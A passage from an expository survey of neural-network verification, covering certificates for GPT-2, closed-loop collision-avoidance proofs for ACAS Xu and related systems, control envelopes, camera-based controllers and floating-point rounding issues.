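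The certificates can reveal differences that a single run of the model does not. Earlier research found two heads in the first layer that seemed to detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified one head on every sentence and the other on only one. At 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

They also tried to prove that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same, which is a property of the whole model's output. At a radius of 0.002, they succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when comparing only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when comparing the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

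These next-token results are not proofs in the sense used for ACAS Xu. The certificates for the first layer rest entirely on mathematical bounds, but for deeper layers and the output, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of their approximation from sampled points and add a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2's output. They can also prove an error bound, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and radius and found none that contradicted a certificate, which is good evidence that the method is sound but does not guarantee it.

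The radii are also too small to include any change of wording. Zhang and colleagues report that they are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution. Each set therefore contains only one actual text, the original, and running the model once on that text already gives the next token. The certificate also proves that nearby embeddings, which no user can type, lead to the same choice.

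Even a strict proof with a larger radius would cover only one choice of token after one text. A 300-token reply takes 300 such choices, each depending on the ones before it, and people can send a deployed model any text they like.

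## Proving that an aircraft steered by a network does not collide

Suppose an open-loop property requires a strong turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead. A network that alternates each second between strong left and strong right turns satisfies this property at every instant. But at 200 feet per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the aircraft's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees. In a minute it drifts about 310 feet sideways, less than the 500 feet it needs. A steady strong left turn would move it about 310 feet sideways in eight seconds.

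Closed-loop verification has to follow the network and the aircraft together. If the network switches from advising a left turn to advising a right turn slightly too early, every later input changes, so small errors can add up. If the network chooses one of five advisories each second, a one-minute encounter has about 10⁴² possible sequences, far too many to check one by one.

### Computing every reachable state

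Julian and Kochenderfer instead divide all possible encounters into small cells, and a verifier works out which advisories the network could give somewhere in each cell. A second program starts from every cell in which an intruder can first appear and moves forward one second at a time. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, it computes where the aircraft could be a second later and marks every cell that this region touches. If the marked cells never include a near mid-air collision and the set of marked cells stops changing, the aircraft will always stay apart.

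For example, suppose that in one cell a level intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the own aircraft, whose vertical speed is between 0 and 2 feet per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. A second later, the intruder is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet above. If the cells are 10 feet high, this range overlaps two of them, so the program treats everything from 200 to 220 feet as reachable, although the aircraft cannot reach 8 of those 20 feet from this cell.

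Such errors can only enlarge the reachable set, so a proof of safety is sound. But if the set includes a collision cell, the collision may exist only in the approximation. Smaller cells reduce the error but take longer to check.

For VerticalCAS, the simplified climb-and-descend system, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, with the smallest near the intruder's altitude. They trained nine networks of 125 units each, for intruders in level flight. The verifier ReluVal, which combines interval arithmetic with splitting the input range, processed 52.5 million queries about the networks in five and a half processor-hours. This proved that the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

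This is compatible with the 3,957 counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found in other VerticalCAS networks. Their study required a correct advisory in every state from which escape was possible, including states that an aircraft following the network might never enter. Reachability analysis leaves out those states.

### How much the pilot and the intruder may vary

The provable separation is 390 feet if the pilot accelerates at exactly the expected rate, for example 12.2 feet per second squared for a first climb or descent advisory. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the acceleration vary by up to 2 feet per second squared in either direction, the separation falls to 215 feet. With a tolerance of 5 it is 101 feet, and with 6 it is only 12 feet and the proof fails. The tolerance of 5 is generous, because it allows first climbs at 7.2 to 17.2 feet per second squared, which includes the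 whole range in the original VerticalCAS model.

Pilot delay was a more serious problem. With a three-second delay, the analysis reached many collision states because the network kept reversing its advice. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an earlier climb advisory then passes through the intruder's altitude, and the network switches to a climb. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal, and could then prove safety despite the delay.

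Turns are harder to analyse than climbs. HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified version of ACAS Xu, needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 processor-hours. The own aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. With exact turn rates and an intruder flying straight, the proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation, but it failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts, so they gave advisories earlier and more often. The new networks were provably safe with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates of both aircraft. An intruder turning at that rate needs half an hour to complete a circle, so it is still flying almost straight.

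The attempt to prove safety failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. If the model lets an equally fast and agile intruder manoeuvre freely, the intruder can chase the own aircraft into a collision whatever the network advises.

### Safe networks that are not robust

Closed-loop safety does not require local robustness. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues tested both properties on networks trained from an early table for ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes, then used the verifier Marabou to measure the share of each box's volume in which the network always gives that advisory. In a sample of 36,375 boxes from 45 networks, the median network was robust in 99.66 per cent of the volume and the worst in 67 per cent.

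They then ran the reachability analysis at fixed speeds of 186 feet per second for the own aircraft and 142 for the intruder. The analysis was inconclusive with a coarse grid of 6.9 million cells, but with a finer grid of 34.6 million cells it proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart. A network can evidently give an unexpected advisory in some places without causing a collision, for instance because a later advisory makes up for it.

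Irfan and colleagues also ran the analysis on the original table, where it guaranteed a separation of only 781 feet. With a turn-rate tolerance of 0.1 degrees per second, it guaranteed 819 feet for the networks but only 410 for the table, which is too little. At 0.2 degrees per second, both proofs failed. If the aircraft began at the same altitude, the proofs held up to 0.5 degrees per second for the networks, the largest value tested, and up to 0.3 for the table. Replacing this table with networks therefore did not make the system harder to prove safe. The results do not show that the networks keep aircraft further apart, because the distances are guaranteed minimums, not actual separations.

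### Proofs for the ACAS Xu networks

The original ACAS Xu networks have twice as many units as the drone networks. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the five that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude. They objected that Julian and Kochenderfer check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second, the speeds used in the paper, close by 1,300 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Clavière and colleagues' method instead encloses the whole flight path between advisories.

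The objection is correct in general, but it does not invalidate the HorizontalCAS proof. The aircraft in that proof close at no more than 385 feet per second. If they are at least 1,046 feet apart at two successive checks, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet between those checks.

Clavière and colleagues assumed that the aircraft steered by the network detects the intruder at a distance of 8,000 feet. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and split a box into smaller ones if the proof failed for it. After 12 days on a 24-core machine, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. The proved share was lowest, at about 75 per cent, for intruders approaching from the left or right. The remaining states may also be safe, but the analysis did not prove it.

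Star sets give tighter bounds than the interval method used in that study. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used them, with the tools NNV and nnenum, to prove ten test encounters safe even when the starting position is uncertain, for example by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. All ten encounters begin with the aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude. In one, both aircraft fly head-on at 600 feet per second from 120,000 feet apart. In another, the own aircraft flies at 497 feet per second and overtakes an intruder flying at 60. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, an earlier version of the work by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, lists all ten.

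The ten encounters cover only a small part of the possible states, and their designers meant them as a challenge for verification tools, not as a complete safety case. The proofs also assume a new advisory every two seconds, while the other studies assume one every second.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the same networks safe over their full operating range, with the aircraft's own speed between 100 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's between 0 and 1,200. Their assumptions favoured the networks: exact sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They instead found real collisions within a minute.

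The method works backwards from collisions. It takes a set of collision states and a last advisory, and finds the states that could have led to them one second earlier. It runs the network on these earlier states and keeps only those in which the network would have given that advisory. It repeats this until no states are left, in which case the collision cannot happen, or until the intruder is beyond the 60,760-foot range at which the system begins to act.

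To make the number of states finite, Bak and Tran round the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading before they reach the network. They first round to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gives 1,267,200 sets of collision states to trace back. When the search finds a path to a collision, they replay it without rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, they halve the steps and search again.

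Several of the collisions they found also occur without rounding:

- An intruder approaches a slow own aircraft from beyond the system's range. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and they still collide.
- A fast intruder comes up from behind while the own aircraft is already moving out of its path. The network turns it back into the path.
- The network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before a collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two numbers mean the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a range.

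Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent the first collision. The second is an induced collision, meaning it would not have happened without the system. Bak and Tran did not search the original table in the same way, so it is unclear whether these faults came from the table or from its compression into networks.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one collision in 21 million encounters when they began at different altitudes. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

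The safety proof covers part of the range of speeds. If the own aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more and the system rounds its inputs, no path leads to a collision at any intruder speed. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the system with rounding, not to the original one, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft. The network would then behave like a very large table, without the need to store one. Because the method runs the network without analysing its weights, it works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few inputs.

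However, this proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft can get up to 2,400 feet closer between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to cover those times.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies of turn advisories. "Own" and "intruder" give the speeds in feet per second.

| Study | Networks | Own | Intruder | Result |
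|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS, 125 units | 200 | 185 | proved |
| Irfan and colleagues | ACAS sXu prototype, 150 units | 186 | 142 | proved |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu prototype, 300 units | 700 | 600 | proved for 90.3% of starting states |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ACAS Xu prototype, 300 units | 100 to 1,146 | 60 to 1,145 | proved around ten encounters |
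| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype, 300 units | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | collisions found |

These results are consistent. The first three studies use fixed speeds, with the own aircraft faster than the intruder, whereas many of the collisions Bak and Tran found involve a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. They also ran their method on the 300-unit networks at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185, and proved the version with rounding safe in 61 seconds. The ACAS Xu networks are therefore safe in some conditions, but a proof at one pair of speeds is little evidence of safety at others.

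"No collision" is false for the early ACAS Xu networks over their full operating range, so it can be proved only for a narrower range or for better networks.

### Using a proved control envelope

Reachability analysis follows the aircraft through time, and its errors can grow with every step. A control envelope avoids this because the reasoning about time is complete before the network is examined. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE.

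Their main example is a car with adaptive cruise control that must not hit the car in front, which drives at constant speed. Write d for the gap, w for the speed at which the gap is closing and B for the strongest braking. Braking fully from closing speed w uses up a distance of w²/2B, so the car can still avoid a crash if

w² ≤ 2B·d.

This condition is the invariant, which must hold after every decision. Suppose the controller chooses a new acceleration a at least every T seconds, where a positive a makes the gap close faster. After T seconds, the closing speed is w + aT and the gap is d − wT − aT²/2. The new state satisfies the invariant if

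(w + aT)² ≤ 2B·(d − wT − aT²/2).

With B = 8 metres per second squared, T = 0.1 seconds and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, full braking takes 25 metres. At a gap of 26 metres, the car is not allowed to hold its speed, because the gap would be only 24 metres at the next decision. At 28 metres, it can hold its speed or accelerate by up to about 3.9 metres per second squared. The envelope is the set of all permitted choices, which always includes full braking. A further condition covers cases in which the cars touch and separate again between two decisions.

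VerSAILLE then works in three steps. First, an engineer proves in differential dynamic logic, the language of the ACAS X theorem, that every controller that stays within the envelope avoids a crash for ever. Next, a program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the controller's choice. Finally, a verifier checks the network against a single open-loop property:

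for every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's choice satisfies the formula.

If this holds, the car starts within the invariant and each decision keeps it there, so it never crashes, however long the trip. Teuber and colleagues proved this step as a general theorem. Within the envelope, the network's decisions can still serve other aims, such as comfort or saving energy.

The property contains squares and many combinations of "and" and "or", which most verifiers cannot handle. A second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the inputs into pieces that do not overlap, so that an ordinary verifier can check each piece. Where the verifier reports a possible counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which no ReLU unit switches on or off. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can test the original curved condition with only a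 few variables. This makes Mosaic complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with 256 units and found that about 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe choices, some of which caused crashes. They retrained it, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, they could prove in about two minutes that the network was safe everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over.

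For comparison, four closed-loop reachability tools were tested on 0.009 per cent of the same state space. Only NNV proved anything. It took almost 12 minutes to show that the car would not crash within the next 0.1 seconds. The comparison favours VerSAILLE, because a person had already supplied the invariant. For a system with no known invariant, finding one may be the hardest part.

### The envelope applied to aircraft

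Jeannin and colleagues proved safe regions for ACAS X, and Teuber and colleagues used these as the envelope for checking eight VerticalCAS networks of 270 units each, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The check covered cases where the intruder flew level and the aircraft were between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the straight-line approximation alone would have produced false counterexamples. The other six of the eight networks failed. Mosaic took about four to five and a half hours per network to list every region in which the network leaves the envelope, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions in each. In one case, the network changes the advisory from a climb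 to a descent and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although another advisory would have avoided it.

Not every listed region leads to a collision, because this envelope uses the stricter safe regions rather than the safeable ones. But with a complete list of suspect regions, rather than a single counterexample, engineers can see where to retrain a network or use a backup controller.

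The two proofs also have a large gap, because Teuber and colleagues left out all "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done. Most of the counterexamples in the earlier Reluplex study of VerticalCAS were advisories of this kind. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed produced counterexamples.

A third experiment shows why good average performance is weak evidence of safety. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier then found that the network makes unsafe choices in large parts of its input range. These choices lead to a crash only in sequences of gusts that the random wind almost never produced.

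### Certificates that a network learns

An invariant such as w² ≤ 2B·d is closely related to what control engineers call a barrier certificate. This is a function of the system's state that is at most zero in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and cannot change from at most zero to positive as the system moves. In the cruise-control example, the barrier certificate is w² − 2B·d. A Lyapunov function is a similar tool for proving stability, and its value keeps falling until the system settles at its target.

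When nobody knows such a function for a system, researchers train a second network to represent one. A verifier must then prove that the learned function has the required properties everywhere, which again involves curved conditions. According to the review by Teuber and colleagues, by 2024 this work had not gone beyond networks of about 30 units in comparable settings, and only linear controllers had been verified for motion in continuous time. Mosaic might help, but Teuber and colleagues left that to future work.

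### What closed-loop tools work on in 2026

Closed-loop verification has its own annual comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's edition, which tested four tools on the same 12 problems as in 2025. One tool, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN. It combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the motion, and divides the set of starting states when the result is too loose.

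The problems are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, the competition for open-loop verifiers. The network in the cruise-control problem has five layers of 20 units each. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools have to show that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds. Each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2, and the following car's starting position varies by only 1. In another problem, the tools have to show that a cart with a rotating weight stays within limits for 20 seconds.

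VerticalCAS is also among the 12. It has nine networks of 100 units, and the intruder flies level. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the pilot may choose from only three accelerations. The encounter is much simpler than those in the ACAS X theorem, where the pilot may choose from a continuous range. Sasaki and colleagues still describe reasoning about networks in physical systems as a key challenge.

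The tools also do not all solve exactly the same problem. One, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, while the problems specify that it makes a new decision at fixed intervals. Sasaki and colleagues therefore present the event as an overview of methods and do not rank the tools.

### Noisy sensors, several aircraft and learned intruders

Sensor error makes both the computation and the proof harder. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder, or 500 feet at 10,000 feet. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long on HorizontalCAS. The proof failed because in many cells the network could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis had to include endless reversals, as in the example at the start of this section. A worst-case proof must allow for a sensor that errs in the worst possible direction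 every second, though a real sensor would rarely do so.

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues instead model the error in the intruder's position as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. They use nnenum to find the possible advisories and a second tool, Verse, to compute where the aircraft can go. But Verse uses simulated flights to estimate how strongly the paths depend on the starting state, so its result holds only with high probability and is not a strict proof.

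All the proofs described here involve a single intruder. A second intruder would add its own position and heading to the model, and a grid as fine as HorizontalCAS's would grow from 74 million cells to about 5 × 10¹⁵. Control envelopes don't need a grid, but the envelope for ACAS X also covers only one intruder.

The intruder in these studies also has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Clavière and colleagues suggest adding further aircraft with their own networks to the model, which they expect to be straightforward if all the networks decide within the same time interval. Two networks with five advisories each would give 25 combinations every second instead of five. But an intruder that follows a known network cannot manoeuvre freely, so a proof might succeed where the worst-case analysis fails. Such a proof would hold only for intruders that carry that network.

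## Networks that read camera images

In the proofs about collision avoidance, the network receives the intruder's position as a few numbers. If the aircraft has only a camera, another network must first extract those numbers from an image. An aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway also needs a network that reads images. A proof would then have to show, for example, that the network locates the runway correctly in every image of a runway. Nobody can state this property in the form that verifiers accept, because no formula determines which arrays of pixel values are images of a runway.

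*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Its controller receives an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 values. If each value has 256 levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and almost all of them look like random noise. An engineer could set limits on the aircraft's position and heading if those were the inputs, but limits on individual pixels cannot separate images of runways from noise. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) report that there is no established method for modelling the range of real-world images mathematically.

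### What robustness around photographs leaves out

Local robustness avoids the problem of defining "runway" by starting from existing photographs and allowing a small change to every pixel. These changes represent noise rather than different conditions, so rain, dusk and skid marks, like the shadows mentioned earlier, can produce images far outside the proved region. An image of an unfamiliar airport may not be close to any of the photographs. Adding photographs helps only with the conditions they show.

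An earlier study of the same taxiing problem searched for and found sequences of pixel noise that make the network steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues object that failing to find such a sequence would not guarantee that none exists, and that pixel noise does not include skid marks or changes in lighting.

### A generator in place of the camera

Their solution was to put a model of the camera in front of the network. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing, taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. From each image, the network estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

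steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 4 metres from the centre line and pointing straight ahead, correct estimates give about −3 degrees. This turns the aircraft towards the centre line at about 3 degrees per second.

A second neural network, the generator, models the camera. It produces an image from p, θ and two other numbers called latent variables, which let it produce different images for the same position and heading. The latent variables mainly represent how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images, together with a network trained to distinguish generated images from simulator images. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original.

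The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two form a single network with four inputs, one fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over all values of the latent variables. The researchers then followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the VerticalCAS proof.

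The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts within 10 metres of the centre line with a fairly small heading error. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

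### How well the generator represents the camera

The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator has four inputs, so its images form only a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images. A real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so the proof's value depends on how close real images are to it.

Katz and colleagues measured this by using the verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. On their scale, a distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black, or to changing all 128 pixels by about 9 per cent of the full range. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. The measurement also showed that another small generator network, which they had trained in competition with the image-checking network instead of by imitation, produced only images from between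 the dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would have left out much of the runway.

One could close the gap by proving that the controller also tolerates noise around every generated image, up to the largest measured distance. Katz and colleagues left this to future work. Even then, the evidence would apply only to 200 metres of one simulated runway, because all the training images came from there. The researchers also excluded the outer values of the latent variables because these often produced images with visible faults. That was reasonable, but it means people decided by eye which images belonged in the specification.

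The computation is no longer difficult for this network. Ladner and colleagues report that nine of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, correctly answered all 60 questions about whether the combined taxiing network stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear approximation. But the images contain only 128 values each. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values.

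Another set in the competition uses generators that draw a vehicle at a given distance ahead, in images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must fall within a narrow range around the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one open. A property may have been refuted because the second network misjudged the distance or because the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

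### Exact camera geometry

If the scene is simple enough, geometry can replace the learned generator. In an ideal camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide appears 15 pixels wide from 3,000 metres away. If the scene contains only white lines on a plain background, formulas like this one determine the whole image from the aircraft's position, so the set of possible images is exact. Santa Cruz and Shoukry took this approach to camera-based landing in 2022 with a framework called NNLander-VeriF. The objection by Katz and colleagues is that an exact mapping from position to image often does not exist in complicated real scenes. The formula has no term for a shadow or worn paint.

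The MetaRoom benchmark instead uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor rooms to calculate what a camera would see as it moves slightly forwards or backwards, or turns slightly. It records the minimum and maximum of each of the image's 5,376 values during the movement. To satisfy a property, the network must recognise the same object, out of 20 kinds, in every image within these limits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6.

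The movements are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels 0.00001 metres in two millionths of a second. If each proof covers that distance in each direction, covering one metre along a single line takes 50,000 proofs. Also covering 10 degrees of rotation about one axis raises the number to a billion.

The designers chose these distances in 2023, so today's verifiers could handle larger ones, and the high success rate also suggests that the distances could be increased somewhat. But the method becomes less precise as the movement grows. Setting separate limits for each pixel also allows images that no camera position could produce, such as one in which the left edge of a table has moved and the right edge has not. Some of the six counterexamples may be images of this kind.

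Researchers are still working on both types of camera model. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) use geometry, while *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses models with a random element.

### Contracts that bound the error

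A perception contract is a limit on how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, and it removes the need to describe the images. The engineer proves that the aircraft is safe as long as every estimate stays within the limit, then tests on labelled images how often estimates fall within it.

The taxiing aircraft shows how the first half works. Suppose the network's estimate of p is always too high by e₁ metres and its estimate of θ by e₂ degrees. The aircraft stops turning when the steering angle is zero, and it stops drifting sideways when θ is zero. It therefore settles where

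0.74(p + e₁) + 0.44e₂ = 0, or p = −e₁ − 0.59e₂.

Errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees leave the aircraft 2.2 metres from the centre line, well within the runway's 10 metres. An engineer can also use the formula to find how accurate the network has to be. Errors that change over time need a fuller analysis, but this involves only the controller and the aircraft's motion, so image size makes no difference.

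The second half relies on sample images, so it is not a proof. If failures were independent, a network that meets the contract on 99.9 per cent of images would get through 1,000 images without a violation only 37 per cent of the time. In practice failures are not independent, because successive images are similar. A low sun that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), by Li, Yang and colleagues, applies contracts to automatic landing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the task into scenarios, so that good results at noon, for example, do not hide bad ones at dusk.

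For collision avoidance, the contract would have to be strict. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an aircraft with a 35-foot wingspan appears 3.5 pixels wide at 10,000 feet. If the network misjudges that width by up to one pixel, its distance estimate can be anywhere between 7,800 and 14,000 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed an error of only 500 feet at that distance, and their proof for turn advisories still failed. A camera with four times the resolution would reduce the distance error to about 7 per cent. The contract would also have to cover intruders that the network misses separately, because a limit on the error of an estimate doesn't apply when there is no estimate.

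Published work on detecting intruders by camera relies on testing rather than proof. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers et al., 2023) provides a set of images and a simulator that measures how well a detector prevents collisions, not only how often it finds the intruder. *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2024) adds simulated bad weather and sensor noise to images of aircraft and measures how much worse detectors perform.

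### Six refuted properties

Four tools found a counterexample to every one of the six properties in the 2026 competition's Collins Aerospace set. This may be a bad result for cameras in aviation, but interpreting it requires further investigation because Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the set when they published their report.

The six properties concern a single network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million input values, as many as in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. This fits a benchmark that Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue*. Its network is a version of YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and detects people and objects at sea in aerial images. The properties are used to check whether the detector still finds an object when the pixels around it change.

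If this is the same set, the counterexamples do not involve runways or intruders. How serious they are depends on how much each pixel may change, which Ladner and colleagues do not report. If the limit is high enough, a counterexample can change a swimmer's pixels to the colour of the sea, and no detector could pass. The result is also weak evidence that verifiers can handle images of this size, because none of the six cases required a proof, and finding a counterexample takes only one successful attack.

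Proofs about object detectors exist for much smaller images. Another set in the competition uses a simplified YOLO network on colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have about 150 times fewer input values. The task is to prove that at least one of the network's many candidate boxes still detects the object under bounded noise. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases and neither proved nor disproved it in the other six.

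Kirov and colleagues suggest that future work examine more meaningful image changes, such as turning a red life jacket blue. Specifying this change requires identifying exactly which pixels belong to the life jacket, and a proof about one photograph would still not cover others.

### Landing by camera

Many landing systems use a network to find keypoints, such as the corners of the runway, and then use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. This makes the network's correct output easier to specify, because a runway corner has one correct position in the image. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for landing systems, Kouvaros and colleagues have proved robustness properties for keypoint networks.

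Separate limits on each keypoint can be misleading, though. From 3,000 metres away, the runway appears 15 pixels wide. If both edges are wrong by one pixel in the same direction, the width stays the same and the estimated sideways position is off by 3 metres. If they are wrong by one pixel in opposite directions, the width becomes 13 or 17 pixels and the estimated distance becomes about 3,460 or 2,650 metres. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses this with specifications that cover several keypoints jointly.

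These are still robustness properties around given images. *LARD 2.0* adds that studies of camera-based landing typically use private data or images from a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Engineers need at least a verbal description of those conditions before they can define a formal set of inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that, in practice, the case for a neural network component often rests mainly on its performance on images kept back from training. The paper proposes examining the features that a landing network computes internally, but says that a full explanation of how such a network works is out of reach.

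### Regions of sentences

Language has the same problem, since no formula determines which sentences mean the same thing. The sentence-sorting tests mentioned earlier, called safeNLP, instead use a box around variants of a sentence. The designers produced the variants by changing letters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence. A network called Sentence-BERT then turned the variants into numbers.

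Such a box is a poor definition of "same meaning". If two variants have the coordinates (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which need not correspond to any sentence with that meaning. In the 30 dimensions of safeNLP, a box has about a billion corners, while the variants are only a few points inside it. If a rephrasing by Vicuna changes the meaning, the box also grows to include sentences that deserve a different answer.

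The proofs cover only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, which takes Sentence-BERT's numerical encoding of a sentence as input. If Sentence-BERT encodes an unusually worded question the same way as an unrelated sentence, the classifier can satisfy every proved property and still give the wrong answer.

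## Whether the proof holds for the software that flies

Even when engineers can state a property exactly, as they can for ACAS Xu, they prove it for a mathematical function, but the aircraft runs a program that only approximates that function. The verifier is also a program and may contain mistakes.

### How rounding changes the output

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It cannot represent 16,777,217 and normally rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose a unit computes

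max(0, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216).

A program that works from left to right gets 0, and one that does the subtraction first gets 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a similar example for the 64-bit format. Software libraries and processors add long sums in different orders to save time, so the same weights can give different outputs on two machines.

Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove on paper. The function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can fall. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, and at x = 15.00000286 it gives about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second number takes it just past 16, where the gaps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as wide as they are near 15, so the computer rounds the denominator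 up and the result drops.

Errors of this kind are usually tiny. Each hidden unit in an ACAS Xu network adds about 50 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in this sum is at most about three millionths of the products' combined size, whatever the order of addition. Later layers can enlarge the error, but it affects the advisory only where two scores are almost equal. Every network has such inputs, because two scores are equal wherever it switches advisories. Rounding does no harm there if both advisories are safe. The relaxed VerticalCAS property of Julian and colleagues allows for this, since it covers only states where at least two advisories leave an escape.

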